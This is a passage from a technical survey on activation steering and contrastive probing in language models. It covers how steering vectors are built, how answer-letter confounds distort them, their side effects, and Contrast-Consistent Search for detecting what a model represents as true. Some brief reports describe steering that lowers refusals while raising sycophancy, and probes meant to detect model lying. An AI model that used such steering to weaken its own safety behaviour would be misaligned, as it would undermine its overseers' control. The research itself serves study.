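Unlike guidance, activation steering reuses one fixed difference, so its effects depend on how the researcher builds that difference. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 behaviors of a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. One behavior was myopia, a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The construction has five steps:

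1. Write the pairs. Each uses a question with two lettered answers, such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter of the myopic answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. Braun used layer 13 of 32 and the position of the answer letter.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the activation there, a list of 4,096 numbers.
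4. In each pair, subtract the patient activation from the myopic one. Then average the differences over all 250 pairs.
5. While the model answers new questions, multiply the average by a contrast strength and add it to the activations at layer 13. A negative strength subtracts it.

The recording position matters because an activation in a language model depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The two copies are identical up to the answer letter, so the difference between their activations is exactly zero at any earlier position. At the letter, the difference contains everything that changes in the activation when one letter replaces the other, including the information about which letter it is.

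The average difference equals the average myopic activation minus the average patient activation, so re-pairing the copies at random would give the same vector. Matching the pairs helps the average only by ensuring that both sides contain the same questions.

Braun also checked how many pairs it takes to build a stable vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For most behaviors, vectors built from 150 random pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to a vector built from 500. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which raises the similarity somewhat.

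### Variants

Other formulas produce different vectors from the same pairs. Suppose an activation has only two entries. The target behavior raises the first entry by 2, and changing the answer letter from A to B raises the second by 3. If the target answer is B in half the pairs and A in the other half, the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3).

A single pair gives one of these two vectors, in which the letter component is larger than the behavior component. The mean over many pairs is (2, 0), which contains only the behavior. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector of Turner and colleagues comes from a single pair, so it also contains every other difference between the two words.

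A third option is the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. In the example, the first entry's average square is 4 and the second's is 9, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which represents only the letter. A balanced confound can therefore cancel out of the mean and still dominate the first principal component. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher must decide which end represents the target.

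Per-head vectors act on individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Inference-Time Intervention trains a probe on each head's output, keeps the heads whose probes best predict the target, and adds a separate mean difference at each of them. A head that tracks the answer letter may still be selected if the letter predicts the target.

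Persona vectors are built from replies the model writes itself, so they don't need ready-made answers. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built them for 53 traits, including empathy, sarcasm and curiosity. For each trait, they had a model write replies under two opposed system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), one asking for the trait and one asking for its absence. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply, then subtracted the average for replies prompted to avoid the trait from the average for replies prompted to show it.

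These pairs contain no answer letters, but the instructions may also change the replies' length, tone or subject. The method also requires the model to follow the instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had no positive examples to subtract the negative ones from.

### What predicts a reliable vector

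Early work mostly reported average effects, which can hide large differences between questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues examined these differences in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which Braun took as a starting point, and found that the same vector often made the target answer less likely instead of more likely. Part of the variation came from models' preferences for certain answer tokens, such as A over B, even when the training pairs were balanced. The same behaviors tended to be hard to steer in both models they tested.

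Braun also found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behavior.

Two properties of the training pairs predict which behaviors are easier to steer. The first is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean. The second is separability. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the averages of the two sides, then divides the distance between these averages by the typical spread around them. Behaviors with higher agreement or separability had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

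Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or five solved examples, but none solved the problem or clearly worked best. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviors.

For a behavior that was hard to steer, the two sides overlapped along the steering vector, but a trained classifier found another direction that separated them completely. This supporting evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classifier had only 1,000 activations to separate in 4,096 dimensions. With so few activations in so many dimensions, some direction almost always separates the two sides perfectly, even if the labels are random.

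Separability can also help researchers choose a layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sweep Less, Steer More* with five behaviors and three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. An exhaustive search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs for each behavior. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest separability achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement with 5 runs. Using the best of the top three layers achieved 97% with 15 runs.

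For open-ended replies, Hundia and colleagues built vectors from opposed system prompts and compared three token positions:

| Where the activations come from | Share of best improvement, top layer | Share of best improvement, best of top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens of the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

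Predicting whether steering worked on a particular question is harder. Hundia and colleagues checked whether the activation for the steered answer lay on the target's side of the midpoint between the two training averages. On multiple-choice questions, this matched the model's answer almost perfectly for myopia, corrigibility and hallucination, whose pairs had separabilities of about 5 to 10. It was close to chance for sycophancy and survival instinct, whose pairs had separabilities of about 1.7 to 2.5. The results were inconsistent for open-ended replies. The test sets had only 50 multiple-choice questions and 32 open-ended prompts for each behavior.

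A vector can also have little effect because the model already shows the behavior. In Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues classed 24 of the 53 traits as "natural", meaning they scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by at most 10 points with it. These included all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. Another 28 traits were steerable.

Agreement and separability don't show what a vector contains. In the two-entry example, each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the mean because the letter varies. If the target answer were always B, every difference would be (2, 3). Agreement would rise to 1 and the spread would disappear, but the vector would represent the letter more than the behavior. A confounded set of pairs can therefore score better on both predictors than a balanced one.

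### Meaning or letter

A confounded vector looks successful as long as the test uses the same letters as the training pairs. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore kept each vector fixed and changed the letters. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behavior as taboo, normal or expected in a situation. In one pair, cooking food on a boat is expected if the person is a chef and taboo if the person is an engineer.

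Both sides of a pair list the same options (A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected) and end with "Answer:", with no answer filled in. The activation at this point comes just before the model's choice, so the difference between the two activations can encode the letter the model is about to choose as well as its judgment. Gao and colleagues built vectors for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 2,048 pairs per vector and a layer about three quarters of the way up the model.

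Suppose A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal in the test. If the taboo-to-expected vector follows the meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it follows the old letters, it should raise C relative to A. The table gives both shifts, averaged over the four models and three contrasts. Each shift is the change in the gap between two options' log-probabilities, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

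| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift toward the old letter | Shift toward the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The shift toward the old letter was larger than the shift toward the meaning under all five new assignments. The two columns are linked because every letter stands for some label. If a vector only raises one letter and lowers another by the same amount, its average shift toward the meaning over the three contrasts is zero when two letters swap meanings, as in the last three rows. When all three letters change meaning, that average is minus half the shift toward the old letter. For a vector that follows only the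 meaning, the two columns are reversed.

Treating the measured shifts as a sum of these two patterns gives a rough estimate of each part. Over the five new assignments, the letter contributes about 3.6 on average and the meaning about 1.0, which add up to roughly the original 4.63. The vectors therefore carried some meaning, but testing them only with the original letters would have overstated the effect of meaning more than fourfold.

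In this test, each letter also kept its place in the list. Gao and colleagues separated the effects of letter and position by reordering the options and replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the vectors' effects depended more on the symbol than on its position. A vector that favored C also favored Z and 3, but less strongly. In the Mistral model, the shift was 4.68 with the original letters, 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and 0.32 with numbers.

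Averaged over all these versions, Mistral's vectors shifted answers by 2.02 toward the old symbol and 0.35 toward the meaning. Llama's and Gemma's vectors also shifted answers more toward the old symbol, while Qwen's shifted them more toward the meaning, by 2.20 compared with 1.55 toward the old symbol.

Without steering, the models classified only about half the scenarios correctly, and guessing would get a third right. But poor understanding of the task doesn't seem to explain the result, because the average preference for the old symbol remained when Gao and colleagues kept only pairs that a model solved under all six letter assignments.

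### Where the letter enters

The preference for the old letter depends on the layer. When Gao and colleagues scaled vectors from different layers to the same length, the vectors from halfway through the models slightly favored the meaning. Those from later layers favored the old letter, most strongly at 75% of the models' depth.

The token position had an even larger effect. Recording activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, reduced the shift toward the old letter by 98%. But it did not give a useful vector for the meaning, because the shift in probability toward the meaning also fell, from 1.7 to 0.7 percentage points.

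To find which part of the vector caused the shift toward the old letter, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to an activation most change the differences between the letters' logits. Depending on the model, 4 to 16 directions captured over 90% of this sensitivity. They then split each steering vector into a part along these directions and a part perpendicular to them. The first part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the shift, while the perpendicular part produced 1.0%.

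The remainder alone moved answers toward the meaning by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the full vector, so we shouldn't conclude that the remainder contains the meaning. Most of the vector's length had almost no effect in this test, which fits the earlier point that very different vectors can have the same effect.

Gao and colleagues also built vectors of the same length directly from the letter sensitivities, without subtracting one scenario from another. These shifted answers toward the old letter about twice as much as the ordinary vectors did. The ordinary vectors also did not improve the models' judgment. With the original letters, models steered with them ranked the two scenarios in a pair correctly 1.5 percentage points less often than models steered with random vectors.

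Per-head vectors had the same problem. In the three models where they increased the target answer in preliminary tests, they shifted answers after reassignment by 6.3 to 7.3 toward the old letter and by −3.1 to 1.7 toward the meaning.

### Where meaning won

Gao and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average again favored the old letter under all five new assignments. Qwen was again the exception and favored the meaning under all five.

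On Social Chemistry 101, which classifies actions as bad, ok or good, the average shift toward the meaning was larger than the shift toward the old letter under all five new assignments. The shift toward the meaning was between 7 and 20 percentage points, and the shift toward the old letter was between −2 and 10.

This doesn't show that moral judgments are easier to isolate than social norms. For three of the four models, the vectors for Social Chemistry 101 came from layers about halfway up, where the NormBank vectors also favored the meaning, and the strength was different too. The pairs also compared unrelated actions, so a vector that follows "good" may contain other differences between good and bad actions. A test with the same layers and equally close pairs would show how much the dataset matters.

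### A repair that changed the label

Answer words can cause the same problem as letters. Yuan and Vlachos's contradiction vector, described earlier, corrected a small Llama model's missed contradictions but cut its accuracy on entailment questions it had mastered from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model got 298 of the 500 questions wrong, each time by reporting a contradiction.

The paper describes the vector's direction in two incompatible ways. The main text describes it as roughly the entailment average minus the contradiction average. Adding such a vector should produce more entailment answers, but the opposite happened. According to an appendix, both groups contained only contradiction questions, with 100 successes that ended in "contradiction" and 100 failures that ended in "entailment". Subtracting the failures from the successes then gives contradiction minus entailment, which fits the results.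 The appendix also describes the successes as few-shot instances, which normally means the prompts included solved examples. If the failure prompts had no such examples, that difference is another confound.

Several checks suggest that the vector changed the label and not the reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, so Yuan and Vlachos could steer each part separately. Steering only during the reasoning fixed none of the errors, while steering only at the label fixed all of them. On three other reasoning tests, shifting the labels' logits by a constant gave the same accuracy as steering.

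One of these tests, CLUTRR, covers family relationships. The model's accuracy was 50% both before and after steering, but steering changed all 100 answers from "entailment" to "contradiction". Half the answers became right and the other half became wrong, so from accuracy alone, the vector would have seemed to do nothing.

Another check is less convincing. Yuan and Vlachos randomly shuffled the success and failure labels before building a vector, and the vector still turned every answer into "contradiction". They attribute this to the link between success and the label. But random shuffling should put similar numbers of both labels on each side and leave mostly noise, so the result needs a better explanation.

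It is also unclear how much the damage depends on the contrast strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without harming entailment. But their results table shows 100% accuracy on the complete question set at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table is right, a weaker vector solved the original problem with no loss on the mastered rules.

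Fixing errors without breaking correct answers would not prove that the reasoning improved. Suppose the model favors "entailment" over "contradiction" by 4 logits when "entailment" is correct, and by only 1 when "contradiction" is correct. Adding 2 to the logit of "contradiction" on every input would fix every error and leave every correct answer unchanged, but adding 5 would also turn the correct answers into "contradiction".

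A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters behaved differently from the Llama model, which has only 1 billion. Qwen's accuracy on entailment questions rose from 45.2% to 74.2%, as false contradictions fell from 270 to 129. Yuan and Vlachos explain that this model's vector points toward entailment, which they take as further evidence that such vectors capture a preference for one label.

The Qwen result can't show whether steering harms mastered rules, because Qwen had not mastered them. Yuan and Vlachos require at least 95% accuracy before steering and acknowledge that Qwen did not reach it. They also report that steering raised Qwen's accuracy on contradictions to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with a vector that favors entailment. The best evidence comes from one very small model at one steering strength. A further test found similar damage on MNLI's more natural sentences, where a vector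 built from failures cut accuracy on mastered questions from at least 95% to 35.4%.

The result was different for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose accuracy on CLUTRR rose from 0% to 100%. Its original replies hardly ever contained a readable label, while the steered model gave both labels correctly. This suggests that the vector removed a formatting problem and let the model use an ability it already had. Yuan and Vlachos conclude instead that the vector forced the model to give a label that happened to be right, but each label was correct for half the questions, so forcing a single label would have scored 50%.

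### Warning signs in the pairs

The clearest warning sign is an answer token that predicts the side of the pair. A researcher can check for this before running the model by trying to guess from the answer letter or word alone which side shows the target behavior. In the NormBank pairs, the correct letter was always C for "expected" and A for "taboo". In the contradiction pairs, every success ended in one word and every failure in another.

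Balancing the letters greatly reduces the problem. Gao and colleagues built new NormBank vectors by averaging over all six ways of assigning the letters. With the earlier vectors, the shift toward the old symbol was larger than the shift toward the meaning by an average of 0.58. With the new ones, the shift toward the meaning was larger by 0.96, although in Mistral the shift toward the old symbol was still slightly larger. The effect with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the effect on answers given as words rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The test used the same six assignments as the training pairs, so it doesn't show how well the new vectors work with other formats.

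Vectors from balanced pairs can also keep their effect when the answer letters change. The multiple-choice sets that Panickssery and colleagues published for hallucination and several other behaviors put the target answer under A and B equally often. When Gao and colleagues exchanged the letters, the published vectors for hallucination and refusal kept 94% to 110% of their effect. A vector that only favored A would have had almost no average effect on balanced questions even before the exchange.

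A link between success and one label is harder to remove. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels so that the successes and the failures each contain both answers equally often. This requires entailment questions that the model gets wrong, but their Llama model missed only 2 out of 500. The more one-sided a model's errors are, the fewer examples are available for balancing. A vector built from such errors probably favors one label unless a test on mastered questions shows otherwise.

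The risk that the letter influences the vector is greatest when the researcher records activations in a late layer just before the answer, because they already reflect which token comes next. Using an earlier layer or position reduces this influence, but as the NormBank results show, it may also produce a vector that has very little effect.

Contrast pairs made of open-ended replies avoid fixed answer letters, and testing on such replies can change whether a vector appears to work. Gao and colleagues applied the published vectors to two Llama 2 models and had three AI judges score the replies from 0 to 10. The refusal vector strongly pushed the models toward the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not measurably increase refusals in open-ended replies. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions, but it raised sycophancy in open-ended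 replies by 1.1 points.

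## What steering changes besides the intended behavior

Even a steering vector that follows the meaning of its target can change other behaviors. A vector for thoroughness may also make a model wordier or more cautious, and a researcher who tests only thoroughness won't notice. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues therefore measured 67 behaviors every time they steered one. The behaviors included using analogies, keeping code changes small, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests.

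The experiments used two of Google's Gemma-3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. Each behavior had its own mean-difference vector, built from about 50 contrasting pairs of prompts. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they targeted.

### Measuring one side effect

The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. To fill in one entry, such as the effect of steering initiative on empathy, the researchers took these steps:

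1. Find the widest range of contrast strengths, positive and negative, at which the text stays coherent.
2. Generate four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range.
3. Have another language model score every reply for empathy, usually from 1 to 4.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt, average the slopes over all prompts, and multiply by the width of the range.

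The slope for one prompt is:

slope = Σ (strength − mean strength) × score / Σ (strength − mean strength)²

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average empathy scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. The top of the fraction is 1.0 and the bottom is 10, so the slope is 0.1. The strengths span 4 units, so steering initiative from the lowest strength to the highest raises empathy by 0.4 points.

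Each model has more than 3,000 such entries. If steering had no side effects, testing each entry at the usual 5% level would still produce over 150 false positives. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the significant entries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / (number of tests). Every entry up to that rank counts as significant. With 3,432 tests, the threshold at rank 1,000 is about 0.015.

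After this correction, 33% of the entries were significant in the smaller Gemma model, 49% in the larger one and 50% in Qwen. Steering one behavior therefore changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Some vectors changed far fewer behaviors than others. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, but steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

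Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered just six entries of the matrix, but the side effects of steering were so much larger that general disturbance is unlikely to explain most of them.

It is less certain that the scores measure the behaviors they are named after. A second AI judge largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation between the ratings and the scores reached the preset minimum of 0.70 for only four behaviors. The matrix is therefore better evidence that steering changes replies in many ways than that it changes any one behavior by a specific amount.

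### A common pattern

Many of the side effects follow a single pattern. In all three models, about 64% of the variance in the matrix lay along one axis, from elaborate replies to terse ones. Vectors at the elaborate end increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and reduced minimal answers, while vectors at the terse end did the opposite.

Longer replies scoring higher could explain only part of this, since a model based on length explained at most 19% of the variance. In replies without steering, the strongest common pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the judge isn't simply treating the behaviors as the same thing.

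Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects came mostly from patterns other than the elaboration axis. In the Gemma models, changes in safety behaviors were among those that depended less on elaboration.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

A common shortcut for predicting side effects is to compare the steering vectors. If the vectors for two behaviors point in similar directions, steering one behavior should also affect the other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is symmetric (cos(a, b) = cos(b, a)).

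Side effects aren't symmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A symmetric measure gives the same forecast for both effects, so it must get at least one sign wrong. If the effects are +0.4 and −0.4, the single forecast with the smallest squared error is zero, which is off by 0.4 for each.

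This asymmetry is possible because the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction that measures it. Suppose the steering vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the one for disclosing uncertainty is (0, 1), while a probe measures thoroughness along (1, −1) and disclosure along (1, 1). The dot products show that each vector raises its own behavior by 1, but the thoroughness vector also raises disclosure by 1, and the disclosure vector lowers thoroughness by 1. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, which does not predict either side effect.

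Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviors left out of the fit. The best of several variants explained 23%. Asymmetry can't be the only reason for this poor result, because when two behaviors affected each other, the two effects usually had the same sign.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similarly weak relationship across seven behaviors and four models. Over 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the side effect was 0.29. When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation fell to 0.04. A low similarity to a model's refusal vector is therefore poor evidence that steering won't affect refusals. In the cross-effect study, this similarity had no positive correlation with the measured change in refusal.

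### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, instead of the roughly 128,000 steered replies needed for a full matrix. They trained a probe to recognize each behavior in a later layer. They also fitted a linear map, W, that predicts activations in that layer from activations in the steered layer. For a steering vector v and a probe direction r, the forecast is:

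predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

This formula can give a different answer when the steered and measured behaviors are swapped, because it represents the steered behavior with a vector and the measured one with a probe.

The forecasts predicted side effects better than cosine similarity did, but they were far from exact. For a new steering vector, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91.

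The method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Ong and colleagues describe the improvement over simple baselines as substantial, but an appendix reports 66% to 75% for plain cosine similarity, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in any model.

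The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behavior is measured, because some behaviors change under almost any steering. A list of the behaviors that other vectors had changed most therefore predicted size better than the forecasting method did. Of the list's top five behaviors, 42% to 54% were among the tenth that changed most, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecasting method. Making the list requires earlier steering experiments on the same model, but someone who has run them can use it to decide what to check first.

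### Comparison with prompting

The damage from steering matters more if a simple instruction can achieve the same result. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using a set of tests called SteerScope. Most of the methods steer activations, but others use prompting or further training.

SteerScope has 15 measures. One scores how clearly a reply expresses a chosen concept, and eleven cover side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias, safety and other qualities. The other three test whether steering works in other languages and how much it depends on the training data. Yang and colleagues summarized the side effects by putting the eleven measures on a common scale and averaging the losses.

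Every activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had larger average side effects. The table shows part of the comparison for the larger model, with English questions and each method at its best overall strength. All three measures range from 0 to 2. A-PSR learns how strongly to steer at each token.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
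|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference over contrast pairs | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt but did more damage. The mean difference was worse than the prompt on all three measures.

The overall result doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. With weights that emphasized only a few measures, this still held for 89% of sets on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

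Steering has the advantage that researchers can adjust its strength, whereas a prompt gives one level of the concept. At high strengths, some steering methods produce the concept more strongly than the prompt does, which may justify their extra side effects in some uses.

SteerScope's results may not apply to other settings. Its models date from 2024 and are small, so the balance may differ in current systems. The single-layer methods all used layer 20, which is 77% of the way up the smaller model but only 48% of the way up the larger one, and some might have worked better at other layers. The tests also add concepts to replies about unrelated subjects, which almost unavoidably makes the replies less relevant. Removing an unwanted behavior might do less harm.

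### Effects on safety

Average scores can hide changes in a few important behaviors. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to hallucinate less, show less bias or refuse fewer requests, then measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety and ability.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average side effects below 2 percentage points. Social behaviors, including sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, were among the most affected. Steering that reduced refusals often made these behaviors worse. Its effects on bias and moral judgment ranged from severe to negligible, depending on the model.

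Some side effects had no obvious connection to the target. For example, steering against hallucinations changed how often models agreed with left-leaning political statements. A Gemma model shifted left by up to 28 percentage points, and a Llama model shifted right by up to 25. A side effect measured in one model may therefore go in the opposite direction in another.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against hallucinations or refusals had a stronger effect on its target, but side effects often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target cases reduced the side effects without eliminating them. This approach worked poorly for bias, because ordinary prompts looked too similar to the ones that needed steering.

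### Three explanations for a side effect

A side effect can come from a confound in the contrast pairs, a real link between two behaviors in the model, or damage from steering too strongly. Better pairs can remove a confound, and a lower strength can limit damage. But if the two behaviors are linked, any vector that changes the target behavior may also change the other.

Three tests help to tell these explanations apart:

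| Explanation | New vector from pairs balanced for the suspected confound | Same vector with its sign reversed | Unrelated vectors of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confound in the pairs | Side effect shrinks, target effect remains | Side effect reverses | Little change |
| Real link in the model | Side effect remains | Side effect usually reverses | Little change |
| Excessive strength | Side effect remains | Harm in both directions | Similar harm |

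Only the first test distinguishes a confound from a real link. In the experiments described earlier, for example, balancing the answer letters greatly reduced the vectors' bias toward one letter. Conversely, *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that when some of the training pairs demonstrate a second behavior, the mean difference tilts toward that behavior.

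In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) edited several steering vectors to remove a part that weakened safety, and the vectors largely kept their intended effect. This suggests that changing the target behavior did not have to weaken safety.

Reversing the vector helps identify damage. At low strengths, some SteerScope methods slightly improved a small model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses. General damage would not depend on the vector's sign, so the vectors must have contained something relevant to the test. The experiment can't show whether that was a confound or a real link.

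*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that amplifying or suppressing a trait too strongly makes text less coherent, although amplification causes problems sooner. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 replies from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5.

Incoherent text also tends to contain more wrong answers. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A drop in accuracy at high steering strength is therefore weak evidence that the target behavior is linked to knowledge or reasoning.

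Raj used comparison vectors to check that the intended effects were not just the result of damaging the model. The steering vectors changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12 percentage points. Comparison vectors of the same size, vectors from randomly relabeled pairs, and random vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did all had average effects near zero.

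The side effects in Raj's experiments look more like damage. Raj chose strengths meant to keep accuracy losses on three standard tests within 3 percentage points, but perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose by 6.6% on average. Prediction quality fell more at higher strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Accuracy on math problems fell by 10 percentage points on average, though each test had only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Raj didn't repeat the comparisons with other vectors for these losses, so the losses could still depend partly on direction.

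Comparing a steering vector only with random vectors may be too easy a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested a vector meant to make a Qwen model perform a certain task. On a normalized scale, its effect was 0.54, and that of a random vector of equal size was 0.18. But three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.09.

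The cross-effect matrix mostly leaves out damage because it measures each side effect as a slope across the steering range. If a score is 2.5 without steering and falls to 2.0 at both ends of the range, the two declines cancel and the slope is zero. Random directions also have weak effects, so confounds and real links are the most likely explanations for most of the matrix.

The elaboration axis may have entered through the contrast pairs, because a prompt that calls for initiative or examples also tends to call for a fuller answer. The common pattern is much weaker in ordinary replies, which gives this explanation some support. Ong and colleagues did not rebuild their vectors from pairs matched for elaboration. If the axis largely disappeared when they did so, many of the side effects they found would come from how they wrote the prompts.

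## Contrastive probing: what a direction found from pairs measures

A confound in the contrast pairs can distort a probe as easily as it can distort a steering vector. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to use a model's activations to detect whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search attaches both "Yes" and "No" to each question and subtracts each side's average activation. Burns and colleagues then train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

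consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gives 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalizes it. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 and 0.25.

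The method answers a question by averaging p(yes) and 1 − p(no) and treating a result above 0.5 as "Yes". The probe may instead have learned to give high values to false statements, so Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each probe and kept the more accurate one.

Across five language models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were 67.2% correct after correcting for their bias toward one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method therefore seemed able to find what a model represents as true even when its output is false.

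### The most prominent difference

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two losses do not single out truth. Take any property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Suppose a probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question with this property, and the reverse for every other question. Both losses are then zero, so a perfect animal detector scores as well as a perfect truth detector. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent such a property or that training would find it.

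Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by adding distractors to the prompts. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the 50 training runs instead produced a probe that identified the random word every time.

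A more realistic distractor had a similar effect. When the prompt included a random opinion from a character ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then predicted her wrong answers on that topic.

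These results don't prove that the probes detect a character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film experiment, a probe could simply detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt.

"Banana" can affect the probe even though it appears on both sides of a pair and might be expected to cancel. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain this as an interaction. A model may encode the combination of "positive" and "Banana" separately from the two words. Suppose the interaction raises the difference between the two sides by 1 in prompts with "Banana" and lowers it by 1 in prompts with "Shed". The average over all pairs is zero, so subtracting it leaves the pattern in place.

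Laurito and colleagues remove it with a method called cluster normalization:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. This should cancel whatever differs between the sides, including truth.
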